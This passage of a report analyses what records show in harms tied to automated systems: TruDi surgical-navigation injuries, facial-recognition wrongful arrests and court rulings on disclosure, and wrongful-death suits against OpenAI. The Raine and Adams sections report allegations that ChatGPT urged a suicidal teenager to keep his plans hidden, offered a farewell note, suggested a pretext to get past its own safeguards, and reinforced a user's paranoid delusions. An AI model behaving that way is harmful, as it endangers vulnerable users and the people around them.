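The form has fields for the type of event (malfunction, injury or death), its date and location, the reporter's occupation, and whether the reporter is a health professional. It also has codes for the kind of problem and a written description, which the FDA may redact to protect trade secrets. An investigator can learn from the description that a surgeon thought the display was wrong, but can learn how many millimetres off it was only if someone measured the error and wrote it down.

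In March 2026, after the Reuters investigation, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which was due to replace the MAUDE database in May. Chen (2026) writes in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Guide* that the old device reports are now in AEMS. According to Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Manufacturers First Introduction FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System*, a MAUDE search returned at most 500 records, went back only ten years and covered a fraction of the fields. Better search will help people find patterns, but it can't supply details that nobody reported. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) adds that the FDA is dropping some adverse event codes, which could make comparisons with older reports harder.

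### What 943 reports left out

The gaps in the TruDi reports are common in reports about medical AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023. It counted how often four basic fields were blank or marked "No information", and compared the results with those for medical device reports in general.

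| Field | Missing in AI device reports | Missing in device reports generally |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73 percent may be too high, since the paper's own counts for that field (610 of 943 reports) give 65 percent. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter sold directly to consumers, account for 594 of those reports. Members of the public who report a problem with a glucose meter may leave more fields blank than hospital staff do, so the higher share of missing data may partly reflect who uses these two products rather than anything about AI.

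The missing fields matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model trained on patients at one hospital may perform worse at another. Investigators who suspect this need to know where each event happened, but none of the 943 reports included a location. Babic and colleagues also argue that the FDA's idea of a malfunction does not suit such problems, because an algorithm can work as designed and still perform badly for one group of patients.

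Only two of the 943 reports were coded as deaths, and neither gave grounds for attributing the death to an algorithm. Both concerned users of the glucose meter. In one, a woman reported her husband's death, and it later emerged that the meter was not involved. In the other, the caller said the user had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the meter had played a part. The FDA instructs reporters to use the death code only when they believe the device caused or may have caused the death, so both reports were probably misclassified. Even a correctly used code would not show whether the algorithm or another part of the device was at fault.

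This study appears to include no reports about TruDi, because the FDA files the system under the product code PGW, which is not among the 20 codes in the data. Counting reports about AI devices requires knowing which devices contain AI, and the FDA describes its own list of them as incomplete.

Reuters used a later version of that list and found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025. At least 115 of them, about 8 percent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying the data, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each. The review may well be correct, but outsiders cannot check it from the reports.

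### Recalls and clinical evidence

A recall is firmer evidence than an injury report, because the company has acknowledged a problem with its product. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 2.6 percent for devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8 percent for those without one, and 7.2 percent where this information was missing.

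The difference between these raw rates shrinks once other characteristics are taken into account, which makes it weaker evidence that testing on patients catches faults before a device goes on sale. In the study's model, a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and a 4.9 percent chance without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Device type was more clearly associated with recall. Products that combine software with hardware, as TruDi does, had a recall rate of 12.1 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for standalone software.

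The study also roughly indicates how much the reporting system misses. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though some reports may exist under names the search missed. Reports coded "insufficient information" or its equivalent concerned 18 devices, and companies had recalled nine of those. A report can therefore be a useful warning even when it has too little detail to identify a fault.

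### What the two patients could obtain

Erin Ralph had a stroke after sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. The surgeon had used a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Ralph alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi misdirected him and that the operation injured a carotid artery. Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of a similar operation in May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026). She alleges in her lawsuit that one of her carotid arteries "blew". Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases.

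Before suing, Ralph tried to find out whether her injury came from a mistake by the surgeon, a mistake by the company monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the navigation device. According to Walker's opinion in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), her lawyer told the court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", and that the monitoring equipment had apparently worked properly. The lawyer called this evidence inconclusive and asked to question Acclarent about the AI and obtain its documents.

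A trial court agreed in April 2024, but the appeals court reversed the order on 7 June, two weeks before Ralph's deadline for suing, because she had not shown why she needed the material before filing a lawsuit. Texas courts restrict such requests to protect companies from open-ended searches, and Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI's supplier and addressing its FDA approval. But Ralph now had to accuse Acclarent of selling a defective product before she could examine the evidence that might show whether it was.

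Both patients sued, and protective orders keep important records from the public. Reuters could not review the surgeon's records in Ralph's case or the material supporting Fernihough's claims. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. It is unclear from the passage Reuters quotes what the 80 percent measured, so the figure cannot be compared with the 2-millimetre limit for tracking.

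The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases alone cannot separate an effect of TruDi from an effect of surgical technique. The surgeon received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, at least $135,000 of which related to TruDi. The surgeon is also a central witness to what the screen showed, and lawyers on either side could question the surgeon's account, because of the fees or because a fault in TruDi would help explain the injuries.

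Both suits were continuing in February 2026. Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Fort Worth that month urged the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery to resolve a discovery dispute themselves. The description fits Fernihough's case. Discovery can help the patient only if useful records exist, and Walker's opinion mentions no recording of the display or of the instrument's path during Ralph's operation.

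### The records that would decide the case

Investigators would need four records from each operation: the software version and the features in use, the instrument position that TruDi calculated, the image it showed the surgeon, and the instrument's true position. Comparing them would narrow down the source of the fault.

| Finding | Probable source of the error |
|---|---|
| The calculated position differs from the true one | The sensor, its calibration, or the alignment of the scan with the patient |
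| The calculated position is right, but the screen showed the tip elsewhere | The display software |
| The tip appeared in the right place, but the software mislabelled the anatomy or suggested an unsafe path | The machine-learning features |
| The position, labels and path were all right | The surgeon's handling of the instrument, or a risk of the operation itself |

The software version would show whether the machine-learning features were installed, and the settings would show whether the surgeon had switched them on. Engineers could also use the original scan and sensor readings to replay the operation on software with and without those features. If the instrument tip still appeared in the wrong place without the features, then the features did not cause that error under the but-for test. The FDA has employed scientists who tested the algorithms in medical devices, but the unit that did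 much of this work lost about 15 of its 40 AI specialists in early 2025, according to current and former staff who spoke to Reuters.

The true position is the hardest of the four to recover, because TruDi itself measured it. Video from the surgeon's endoscope, a thin camera inserted through the nose, could show which structures the tip was touching. A scan after the operation could show where the artery was injured, but not always where the tip was when the surgeon relied on the screen. According to Fernihough's suit, an Acclarent representative was watching the operation. The representative may remember what the screen showed, but anyone's memory is unlikely to be precise enough to establish whether the displayed position was off by a few millimetres.

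## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition: records of the search and of the police work

The TruDi lawsuits lack a reliable record of where the instrument was. After a wrongful arrest, by contrast, investigators can often use bank or work records to show that the suspect was somewhere else. Finding out why police suspected that person is harder. It requires records of the software's search and of what officers did with the result.

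### How a search works

Police begin with a probe image, a picture of someone they want to identify, often a still from a security camera. An operator may brighten it or rotate the face towards the front. The software converts the face into a code called a faceprint and compares it with faceprints from a database of mugshots or driving licence photos. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a candidate list, highest score first. An analyst reviews the list and decides which candidate, if any, to send to the detective as a lead.

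A high rank in facial recognition results is weak evidence of identity. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae* (2025), which relies heavily on a National Academy of Sciences report, explains that each developer scores similarity on its own scale, so a score is not a probability. Systems used in criminal investigations return a set number of candidates, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the probe image is not in the database, the system still returns a full list of candidates, all of them wrong.

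The analyst can add a further error. Suppose an analyst wrongly accepts 1 percent of photos that show someone else, and the list has 50 such photos. If each judgement is independent, the chance of correctly rejecting all 50 is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, the analyst picks an innocent person, so even a low error rate per photo can make an error likely somewhere in a long list.

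### Robert Williams in Detroit

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours. They accused him of stealing five watches from a Shinola shop 15 months earlier.

His lawsuit ended in a settlement, so no court decided what had gone wrong. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), written by his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan. It gives his side's allegations, but it also quotes police documents and public remarks by James Craig, then the police chief.

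According to the complaint, the thief spent two minutes in the shop, mostly with his back to the cameras, and wore a baseball cap that shaded his face. In March 2019, a detective chose a still from the footage, and the Michigan State Police ran the search. Their report listed Williams as an investigative lead. The matching photo came from an expired driving licence. His newer licence photo was also on file but did not come up as a likely match. The report included neither the score nor the other candidates, and Detroit police did not ask for them.

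A second detective took over in May. He placed Williams's current licence photo among five others and tried to show them to the shop's employees, but none took part, including a salesperson who had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds. In July, he instead showed the photos to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She already knew that facial recognition had produced a match, and she compared the photos with a still from the video before picking Williams. Her identification added little independent evidence, because she was repeating the software's comparison with footage from the same cameras. Nobody recorded the session or noted how confident she was.

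The detective wrote his warrant request the same day. It did not mention that the image was poor, that the licence had expired or that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. Neither the prosecutor nor the magistrate received the video. These and other claims are not all equally well supported.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The probe image was blurry | Craig acknowledged this at a public meeting in July 2020 |
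| The detective's work was "sloppy" | Craig told the city's police board so |
| The state police report warned that it was "not a positive identification" | The complaint quotes the report |
| The warrant request called the search result a "hit" | The complaint quotes the request |
| The contractor knew about the match before the line-up | Williams's allegation |
| Police had a number plate from related thefts that had no link to Williams | Williams's allegation |
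| Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft | Williams's allegation |

On this account, the search was a cause of the arrest under the but-for test, because police had no other reason to investigate Williams. The line-up was probably a cause too, since the detective sought a warrant only after the contractor had picked him out. It is less certain that a complete warrant request would have prevented the arrest, because nobody knows how the magistrate would have ruled.

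The reason the software picked Williams is also uncertain. He is Black, and the complaint cites federal tests in which two algorithms from the company Rank One misidentified Black people far more often than white people. Detroit and the state police used the same supplier, which recommended algorithms from either Rank One or NEC. Bias could plausibly have contributed, but a general error rate cannot show whether a white man in an equally poor image would also have been falsely matched. The candidate list would help by showing how far Williams scored above the next person and where his newer photo ranked. Rerunning the search could replace a missing list only if the state police still had the software version and database from March 2019.

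### What Detroit agreed to record

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) contains the settlement, in which Detroit admitted no liability. The court can enforce the settlement for four years. Detroit police may now use facial recognition only to investigate violent crimes and the most serious home invasions. Before seeking a warrant, they need independent evidence beyond a facial recognition lead and a line-up. Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up, and the officer running it must not know which photo shows the suspect. Officers must record the session if possible, and the witness must say how confident they are.

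Police must also attach a report on the search to any warrant request for the person it names. That report, or a second form that the analyst completes, must include:

- the original probe image and any edited version
- anything that makes the image less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face
- the date of the matching photo
- the number of other photos of the same person in the database, with their dates

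In Williams's case, the magistrate would have learned from these disclosures that the image was poor and that a newer photo of Williams existed. But the report form has no space for similarity scores or the rank of the chosen image, though it has a box for the number of candidates.

Detroit must also keep an audit trail of searches for at least one year, with the user's name and unit, the date, the case number and the reason for each search. A year is short, given that Williams sued 25 months after the search that identified him. The report in a case file may be kept longer, but investigators need the audit trail to find searches that officers left out of the file.

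Detroit's Crime Intelligence Unit had logged search requests since February 2017, which made it possible to look for other cases like his. The settlement gave the department's Civil Rights Division 180 days to identify every case up to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead. The auditors had to check each case for independent evidence and notify the prosecutor if there was none beyond the lead and a line-up. The audit could uncover a weak case even if the defendant had never heard of the search.

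However, the department was auditing itself, so an interested party controlled the evidence, as Tesla had after the Key Largo crash. The audit clause does not require the department to publish the results or to tell the people it arrested.

### Angela Lipps and another department's search

TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of bank fraud there, but she said she had never been to the state. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crime. The authorities dismissed the charges, and she left jail in December after more than five months in custody.

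Fargo police had no facial recognition software of their own. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* reports that police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar fraud. They ran the faces on the suspects' fake IDs through their software, which connected Lipps to the case. Fargo detectives received this information and wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photos.

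Because of this mistake, the quality of the match hardly mattered. A fraudster can put someone else's photo on a fake ID, so the match may have been accurate, and the photo may even have been of Lipps, but that would not show who had used the card. A note of which images West Fargo had searched could have corrected the detectives' assumption before the arrest, which better software would not have done. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said he learned of the error only in March 2026, about eight months after the arrest.

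West Fargo police said they had shared the connection to Lipps at Fargo's request. Their own detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in the West Fargo case. The two departments treated the same lead differently, but they were investigating separate incidents and may have had different evidence.

Zibolski acknowledged mistakes and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), issued on 25 March, bars officers from using other police departments' searches and allows only those from approved intelligence centres, such as those run by the state or the FBI. A supervisor must approve each request and review the case before it goes to a prosecutor, and a commander should review the department's searches every month.

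Officers must record who requested the search, its purpose, which agency ran it, the results, the number of leads, and what else they did to confirm the person's identity. The requirements do not mention scores or the full candidate list, and they do not expressly include the probe image, even though confusion about that image led to Lipps's arrest. The ban on other departments' searches makes the same mix-up less likely, but Fargo may still depend on outside records because an intelligence centre is also a separate organisation.

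Lipps sued the city and a detective in September 2026. She is seeking $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that by early December, Fargo had asked the federal court to throw out the case.

### Searches that defendants never hear about

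Williams and Lipps both learned that facial recognition had led police to them, but many defendants do not. In October 2024, The Washington Post reviewed records of more than 1,000 investigations from police departments in 15 states and reported that officers often left the software out of their reports and described the identification in vague terms. In January 2025, the newspaper reported that few departments keep records of their searches. It examined 23 departments that had detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence of guilt.

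Those 23 departments are not a random sample, so the result is not a national rate. Departments that keep good records may also be more careful than the rest. But the missing records limit any count of wrongful arrests. A defendant who never learns of a search also has no reason to ask for its results.

The New Jersey attorney general's office did not track how many agencies used facial recognition, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). Tamar Lerer, of the state's public defender's office, told the outlet that a year after a court had ordered disclosure in State v. Arteaga, prosecutors were still failing to give defence lawyers information about searches.

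### State v. Arteaga and the 13 items

On 29 November 2019, a man with a handgun robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950. Analysts at a state intelligence centre found no match for a still from the security video and offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective captured another still and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked him from sets of photos. One of them was not there during the robbery but thought she had seen the robber in the shop earlier.

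*State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023) lists 13 items that Arteaga's lawyers requested, from the software's name to its source code. Prosecutors supplied two of them, the matching photo and the candidate lists with their scores. The trial judge refused to order the rest because, in her view, the search had only produced a photo for the line-up and the arrest was based on the employees' identifications.

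The appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that if the search returns the wrong person, the police build a line-up around that person and the witness has no chance to choose the real robber. The court concluded that the reliability of the search affects the reliability of the identification. The New York police had run the search for the New Jersey investigation, so the court also rejected the argument that the records were New York's responsibility. It ordered disclosure of all 13 items but let the prosecution keep the employees' identifications as evidence.

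Arteaga never received the remaining records. Prosecutors said they could not provide them, largely because the search had taken place in another state, the New Jersey Monitor reports. Arteaga had denied the robbery and said he had never been to New Jersey, but after nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, he pleaded guilty so that he could return to his children. The plea ended the case before his lawyers could test the match, so his arrest, unlike Williams's, has not been established as wrongful.

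### State v. Miles and two different candidate lists

Tybear Miles is charged with murdering Ahmad McPherson, who was shot in Jersey City on 5 June 2021. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a police informant watched video recorded about two blocks from the shooting and recognised a man known as "Fat Daddy". The informant, who had not seen the shooting, gave police the man's Instagram username. An officer ran a facial recognition search on the profile photo and reported "a positive match" for Miles. The informant later identified Miles as Fat Daddy from a mugshot.

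The officer's phrase omits most of the search results. Prosecutors disclosed results from what appear to be two searches, each with ten candidates. Miles ranked eighth in the first, and five different photos of him filled the top five places in the second. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender attributes the first search to NEC's algorithm and the second to Rank One's, and notes that neither list includes scores.

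The algorithms may have scored the same photos differently, or the searches may have used different databases or different versions of the probe image. The disclosed pages do not show which explanation is correct. The number of photos also matters, because someone with five photos in a database has five chances to appear on the list.

An employee of the New Jersey State Police searched the agency's system and found no record of the request, Miles's name or the case number. The officer's report names a facial recognition system belonging to a regional drug enforcement programme, so prosecutors may have asked the wrong agency, but this is a guess. The Supreme Court's opinion does not resolve where the results came from.

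### Whether a lead has to be disclosed

Prosecutors argued that they did not need to prove the search reliable because they would not use it at trial. The Hudson County Prosecutor's Office's *Letter in Lieu of Brief on Behalf of the State* (2026) points out that people who knew Miles, including his sister and a former girlfriend, identified him in footage from a grocery shop rather than from photos supplied by the software. The informant had also given police details of Fat Daddy's girlfriend, including an address and a car, which could have led them to Miles without the search. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, also argued that the search played only a minimal role.

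In terms of the but-for test, prosecutors were arguing that police would have found Miles without the search. That argument is stronger than it would have been for Detroit, where only the search led police to Williams. But it is still a prediction, because police interviewed the sister and former girlfriend only after the search gave them Miles's name. Both women identified him in images from about 90 minutes before the shooting, and no witness identified him as the gunman.

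Prosecutors added that they had already disclosed the officer's report, the Instagram photo and the candidate lists. Defence lawyers could use these to ask officers why they had not investigated the other candidates. The state's attorney general, who supported the prosecution, accepted that basic information about how police use a search should be disclosed.

The public defender answered that a search can shape an investigation whether or not a jury hears about it. Some programs have error rates many times higher than the best ones, so lawyers cannot judge a match without knowing which program produced it. The other names on the lists help the defence less. They belong to people who resemble Fat Daddy's profile photo, so they matter less as alternative suspects if Miles is Fat Daddy. A man from the neighbourhood recognised Fat Daddy in the grocery footage, and Miles's sister identified her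 brother in the same footage, which supports the link between Miles and Fat Daddy without relying on the software.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 24 June 2026. It refused to apply Arteaga's 13 items as a fixed checklist, because what a defendant needs depends on the case. But it ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools police had used and how, and said this disclosure would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

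| Item ordered in Arteaga | Treatment in Miles |
|---|---|
| Software name, maker and version | Disclose |
| Source code | Not on the present record |
| Facial measurements the software uses | Not addressed separately; withheld for now if proprietary |
| Error rates and results in federal tests | Disclose key performance figures, including public documents on error rates |
| Original and edited probe images | Disclose |
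| Matching photo, candidate list and explanation of scores | Disclose; prosecutors had already supplied part |
| Details of the database | Disclose information about the database |
| Analyst's report, name and training | Disclose |

The court said these records could help Miles by casting doubt on the witnesses' identifications, exposing weaknesses in the investigation, or pointing to another suspect.

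### Source code and missing records

For source code and other trade secrets, the court kept a two-step test from an earlier case about DNA software. The side that wants secrecy must first show good cause, and the defendant must then show a specific need for the material. Arteaga had supported his request with a detailed statement from an expert. Miles had not, and his lawyer told the court that he did not know how helpful the code would be. The court left the question open until both sides know more about the software.

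The source code may be of limited use. The Hudson County Prosecutor's Office quotes Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed his own brief, as saying that source code and facial measurements "would not be particularly useful". Modern systems use neural networks, which learn from examples and whose calculations people cannot easily interpret. Arteaga's expert wanted information about the model and its training data to check for bias. To learn why a particular search returned a particular man, it would probably be more useful to rerun the original probe image, with and without small edits. That requires the same software version and database, but not necessarily the code.

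Courts elsewhere have dealt with missing candidate lists. In United States v. Delisfort (2025), an Army appeals court dismissed a case without prejudice, which allows the government to bring it again. The search was the government's only means of identifying the defendant. Prosecutors had never supplied the other candidates, and they had turned over video on the eve of trial. In State v. Archambault, a Minnesota case from 2024, the authorities had failed to preserve the initial list. The judge found the software too unreliable for its results to be used at trial, and so did not rule on the missing list. The prosecution continued because someone had identified the defendant independently of the search.

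In Miles, the Supreme Court left the choice of remedy to the trial judge if prosecutors cannot produce the records. Arteaga's guilty plea had ended his case before any judge had to make that choice.

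## Raine v. OpenAI: a full transcript and a disputed cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his devices after his death and found his conversations with ChatGPT, so they had the central record before they sued, whereas Francisco Arteaga never received most of the records behind his arrest. According to the family's amended complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and later wrote to it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts.

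Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and failed to warn users of its dangers. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and both sides rely on the same conversations.

### What the conversations can show

The conversations record what Adam and ChatGPT wrote, and in what order. The complaint alleges that in the last three weeks of his life he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him harmful information, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell note. OpenAI's public response objected to the selection of passages rather than their wording, saying the family had quoted "selective portions" that needed more context, according to PC Gamer.

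Saved conversations usually leave out part of what the model received. ChatGPT also works from standing instructions that users do not see, and its memory feature, which Adam had left on, carries details from one conversation into later ones. Investigators need those instructions and memories to find out why ChatGPT replied as it did.

The family reconstructs ChatGPT's instructions from rules that OpenAI published for its models. Until May 2024, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. According to the complaint, OpenAI then told it to let users feel heard and to stay in the conversation, while not encouraging self-harm. The complaint alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to take extra care instead. The published rules are good evidence of what OpenAI intended, but establishing the exact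 instructions in force on a given night would require the company's own configuration records.

### What the safety scores can show

OpenAI also has software that scores messages and images for content such as violence and self-harm. The complaint alleges that this software analysed everything Adam sent, and it cites the following figures.

| Allegation | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|
| Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times | How many of ChatGPT's mentions were warnings or offers of help |
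| The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content | Who wrote them, and what score triggers a flag |
| Of these, 181 scored above 50 percent and 23 above 90 percent | When the software calculated the scores |
| Flagged messages rose from 2 or 3 a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025 | Whether anyone at OpenAI noticed |
| The last image Adam uploaded scored 0 percent | Why the software missed it |

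If OpenAI's systems calculated and stored these scores as Adam wrote, the scores are strong evidence that those systems had detected warning signs months before he died. The complaint presents them that way but does not explain how the family's lawyers obtained them. The complaint names OpenAI's Moderation API, a checking service that outside developers can use, so the lawyers could have run the saved conversations through it after his death. Scores from such a replay would show that the software could recognise the messages, but not that it had flagged them while he was alive. OpenAI's own logs could settle the question if they recorded the time, score and software version for each message.

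The scores also rate content, not the danger to the writer. A student's essay about a suicide in a novel might score higher than a quiet farewell. More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of the 377, scored 50 percent or less. The last image scored 0 percent even though the earlier conversations made its meaning clear, which shows the weakness of judging each item alone. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could also analyse whole conversations, and that doing so "would have revealed" the warning signs. This wording suggests that the family has no evidence that OpenAI ran such an analysis on Adam's account.

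The weekly counts of flagged messages could have raised an alarm even if the individual scores did not. Adam's total use also grew, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" here means messages, very roughly 1 percent were flagged both early and late. Monitoring only that percentage might therefore have shown no change, even though the number of flagged messages rose at least sixfold.

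None of the figures shows that a person at OpenAI read the messages or decided what to do about them. In another California lawsuit, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI flagged her stalker for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Unlike a score, a deactivated account shows that the company acted on what it had detected.

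### OpenAI's defence and the family's answer

OpenAI argued in its November 2025 answer to the complaint that a full reading of Adam's chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) also reports OpenAI's claim that he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

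OpenAI also blamed how he used ChatGPT. Its lawyers said he had disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings, The Decoder reports. TechSpot quotes the company's argument that his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI's terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm.

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called this response "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Futurism, he said OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it rushed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to market without full testing. He said the company had no explanation for ChatGPT's conduct in the last hours of Adam's life, and that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act". The complaint alleges that ChatGPT suggested a pretext under which it would answer Adam's questions. If the conversations confirm this, the argument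 that he tricked the chatbot is much weaker.

The 100 referrals and the harmful replies can both be real. The family acknowledges in its complaint that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam crisis resources, but alleges that it then carried on with the subject. A total for seven months does not show when the referrals came or what ChatGPT wrote next. OpenAI acknowledged in a post published the day the family sued, and quoted in the complaint, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

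The family cites OpenAI's test results as support for this. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns. These results make it more plausible that ChatGPT's replies to Adam reflected a general weakness, and they support the claim that OpenAI had used the wrong kind of test. They don't show what difference a better test would have made for Adam.

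OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the judge and the lawyers can compare each side's account with the whole record. The public has only the passages the family selected and OpenAI's summary of the rest.

### Whether he would have died without ChatGPT

Adam's earlier risk of suicide is hardly in dispute, despite what the two sides' statements suggest. The family's own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Under the but-for test, that risk does not rule out ChatGPT as a second cause. He had lived with these thoughts for about five years, so the family has reason to ask what changed. ChatGPT is one answer, but there were other changes, including the recent deaths of his grandmother and his dog, which he told ChatGPT about in late 2024.

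The result of the test also depends on the alternative being imagined. If Adam had never used ChatGPT, he would have received neither its harmful replies nor its referrals to help. If he had used a version that refused harmful requests and ended the conversation, he might have turned to a relative, searched elsewhere or done nothing. The family's design-defect claim mainly requires a comparison with a safer ChatGPT, while OpenAI's evidence about his earlier life bears more directly on whether he would have been in danger without a chatbot.

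Engineers could test part of this by replaying the conversations with GPT-4o under its older instructions to see whether ChatGPT would have replied differently, at least to the first message they tried. After one changed reply, however, the rest of the recorded conversation is no longer reliable, because Adam might have written something else next, and no replay can show what he would have written or done. Uber's engineers did not have this problem when they replayed the Tempe crash, since Herzberg's path did not depend on how the software classified her.

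The family's best evidence on this point is an exchange in which, according to the complaint, Adam Raine wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden. If he had let his family find out, they might well have stepped in. OpenAI's best evidence is his statement that he had already reached out to people he trusted. Both depend on what a distressed teenager told a chatbot about other people. Relatives, friends and any doctors who treated him could make one account more likely by testifying whether he approached them and how they responded. What he would have done otherwise would still be a matter of judgement, just as the Key Largo data could not show whether George McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot.

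### Suzanne Adams and the conversations of a dead user

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, in San Francisco that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Soelberg's paranoid belief that his mother was part of a conspiracy against him. OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings, according to TechBriefly (2025).

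The Adams estate has much less of the record than the Raines do. Soelberg posted videos of some of his conversations on YouTube, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit Over ChatGPT's Role in Murder Case*. Fortune (2025) reports that the public conversations include no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. It also reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history. Particle's *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* reports that OpenAI cited a separate confidentiality agreement, and that the news site Ars Technica found no clear OpenAI policy on what happens to users' data after they die.

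The missing conversations could help either side. They might include a discussion of violence that Soelberg chose not to post, or show ChatGPT urging him to get help. The estate has to argue from the passages Soelberg selected for an audience while delusional, but OpenAI can read the rest. A chat history may contain private details about people who had no part in the deaths, so a company has a legitimate reason not to hand it to anyone who asks. But OpenAI is the defendant, and outsiders can't check its reasons, just as they couldn't check Tesla's search for the Key Largo data.

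Access to the conversations also depends on who is asking. The Raines sued partly on their son's behalf and already had his devices. The Adams estate represents the user's victim. Soelberg's own estate brought a separate federal suit about three weeks after the bank did, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate can claim to act for the account holder, which may give it a better argument for seeing the conversations.

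In April 2026, the federal judge, Seeborg, refused to pause that suit while the state case went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The same distinction applies to safety scores, so a high score for self-harm would be weak evidence that OpenAI knew Soelberg might attack his mother.

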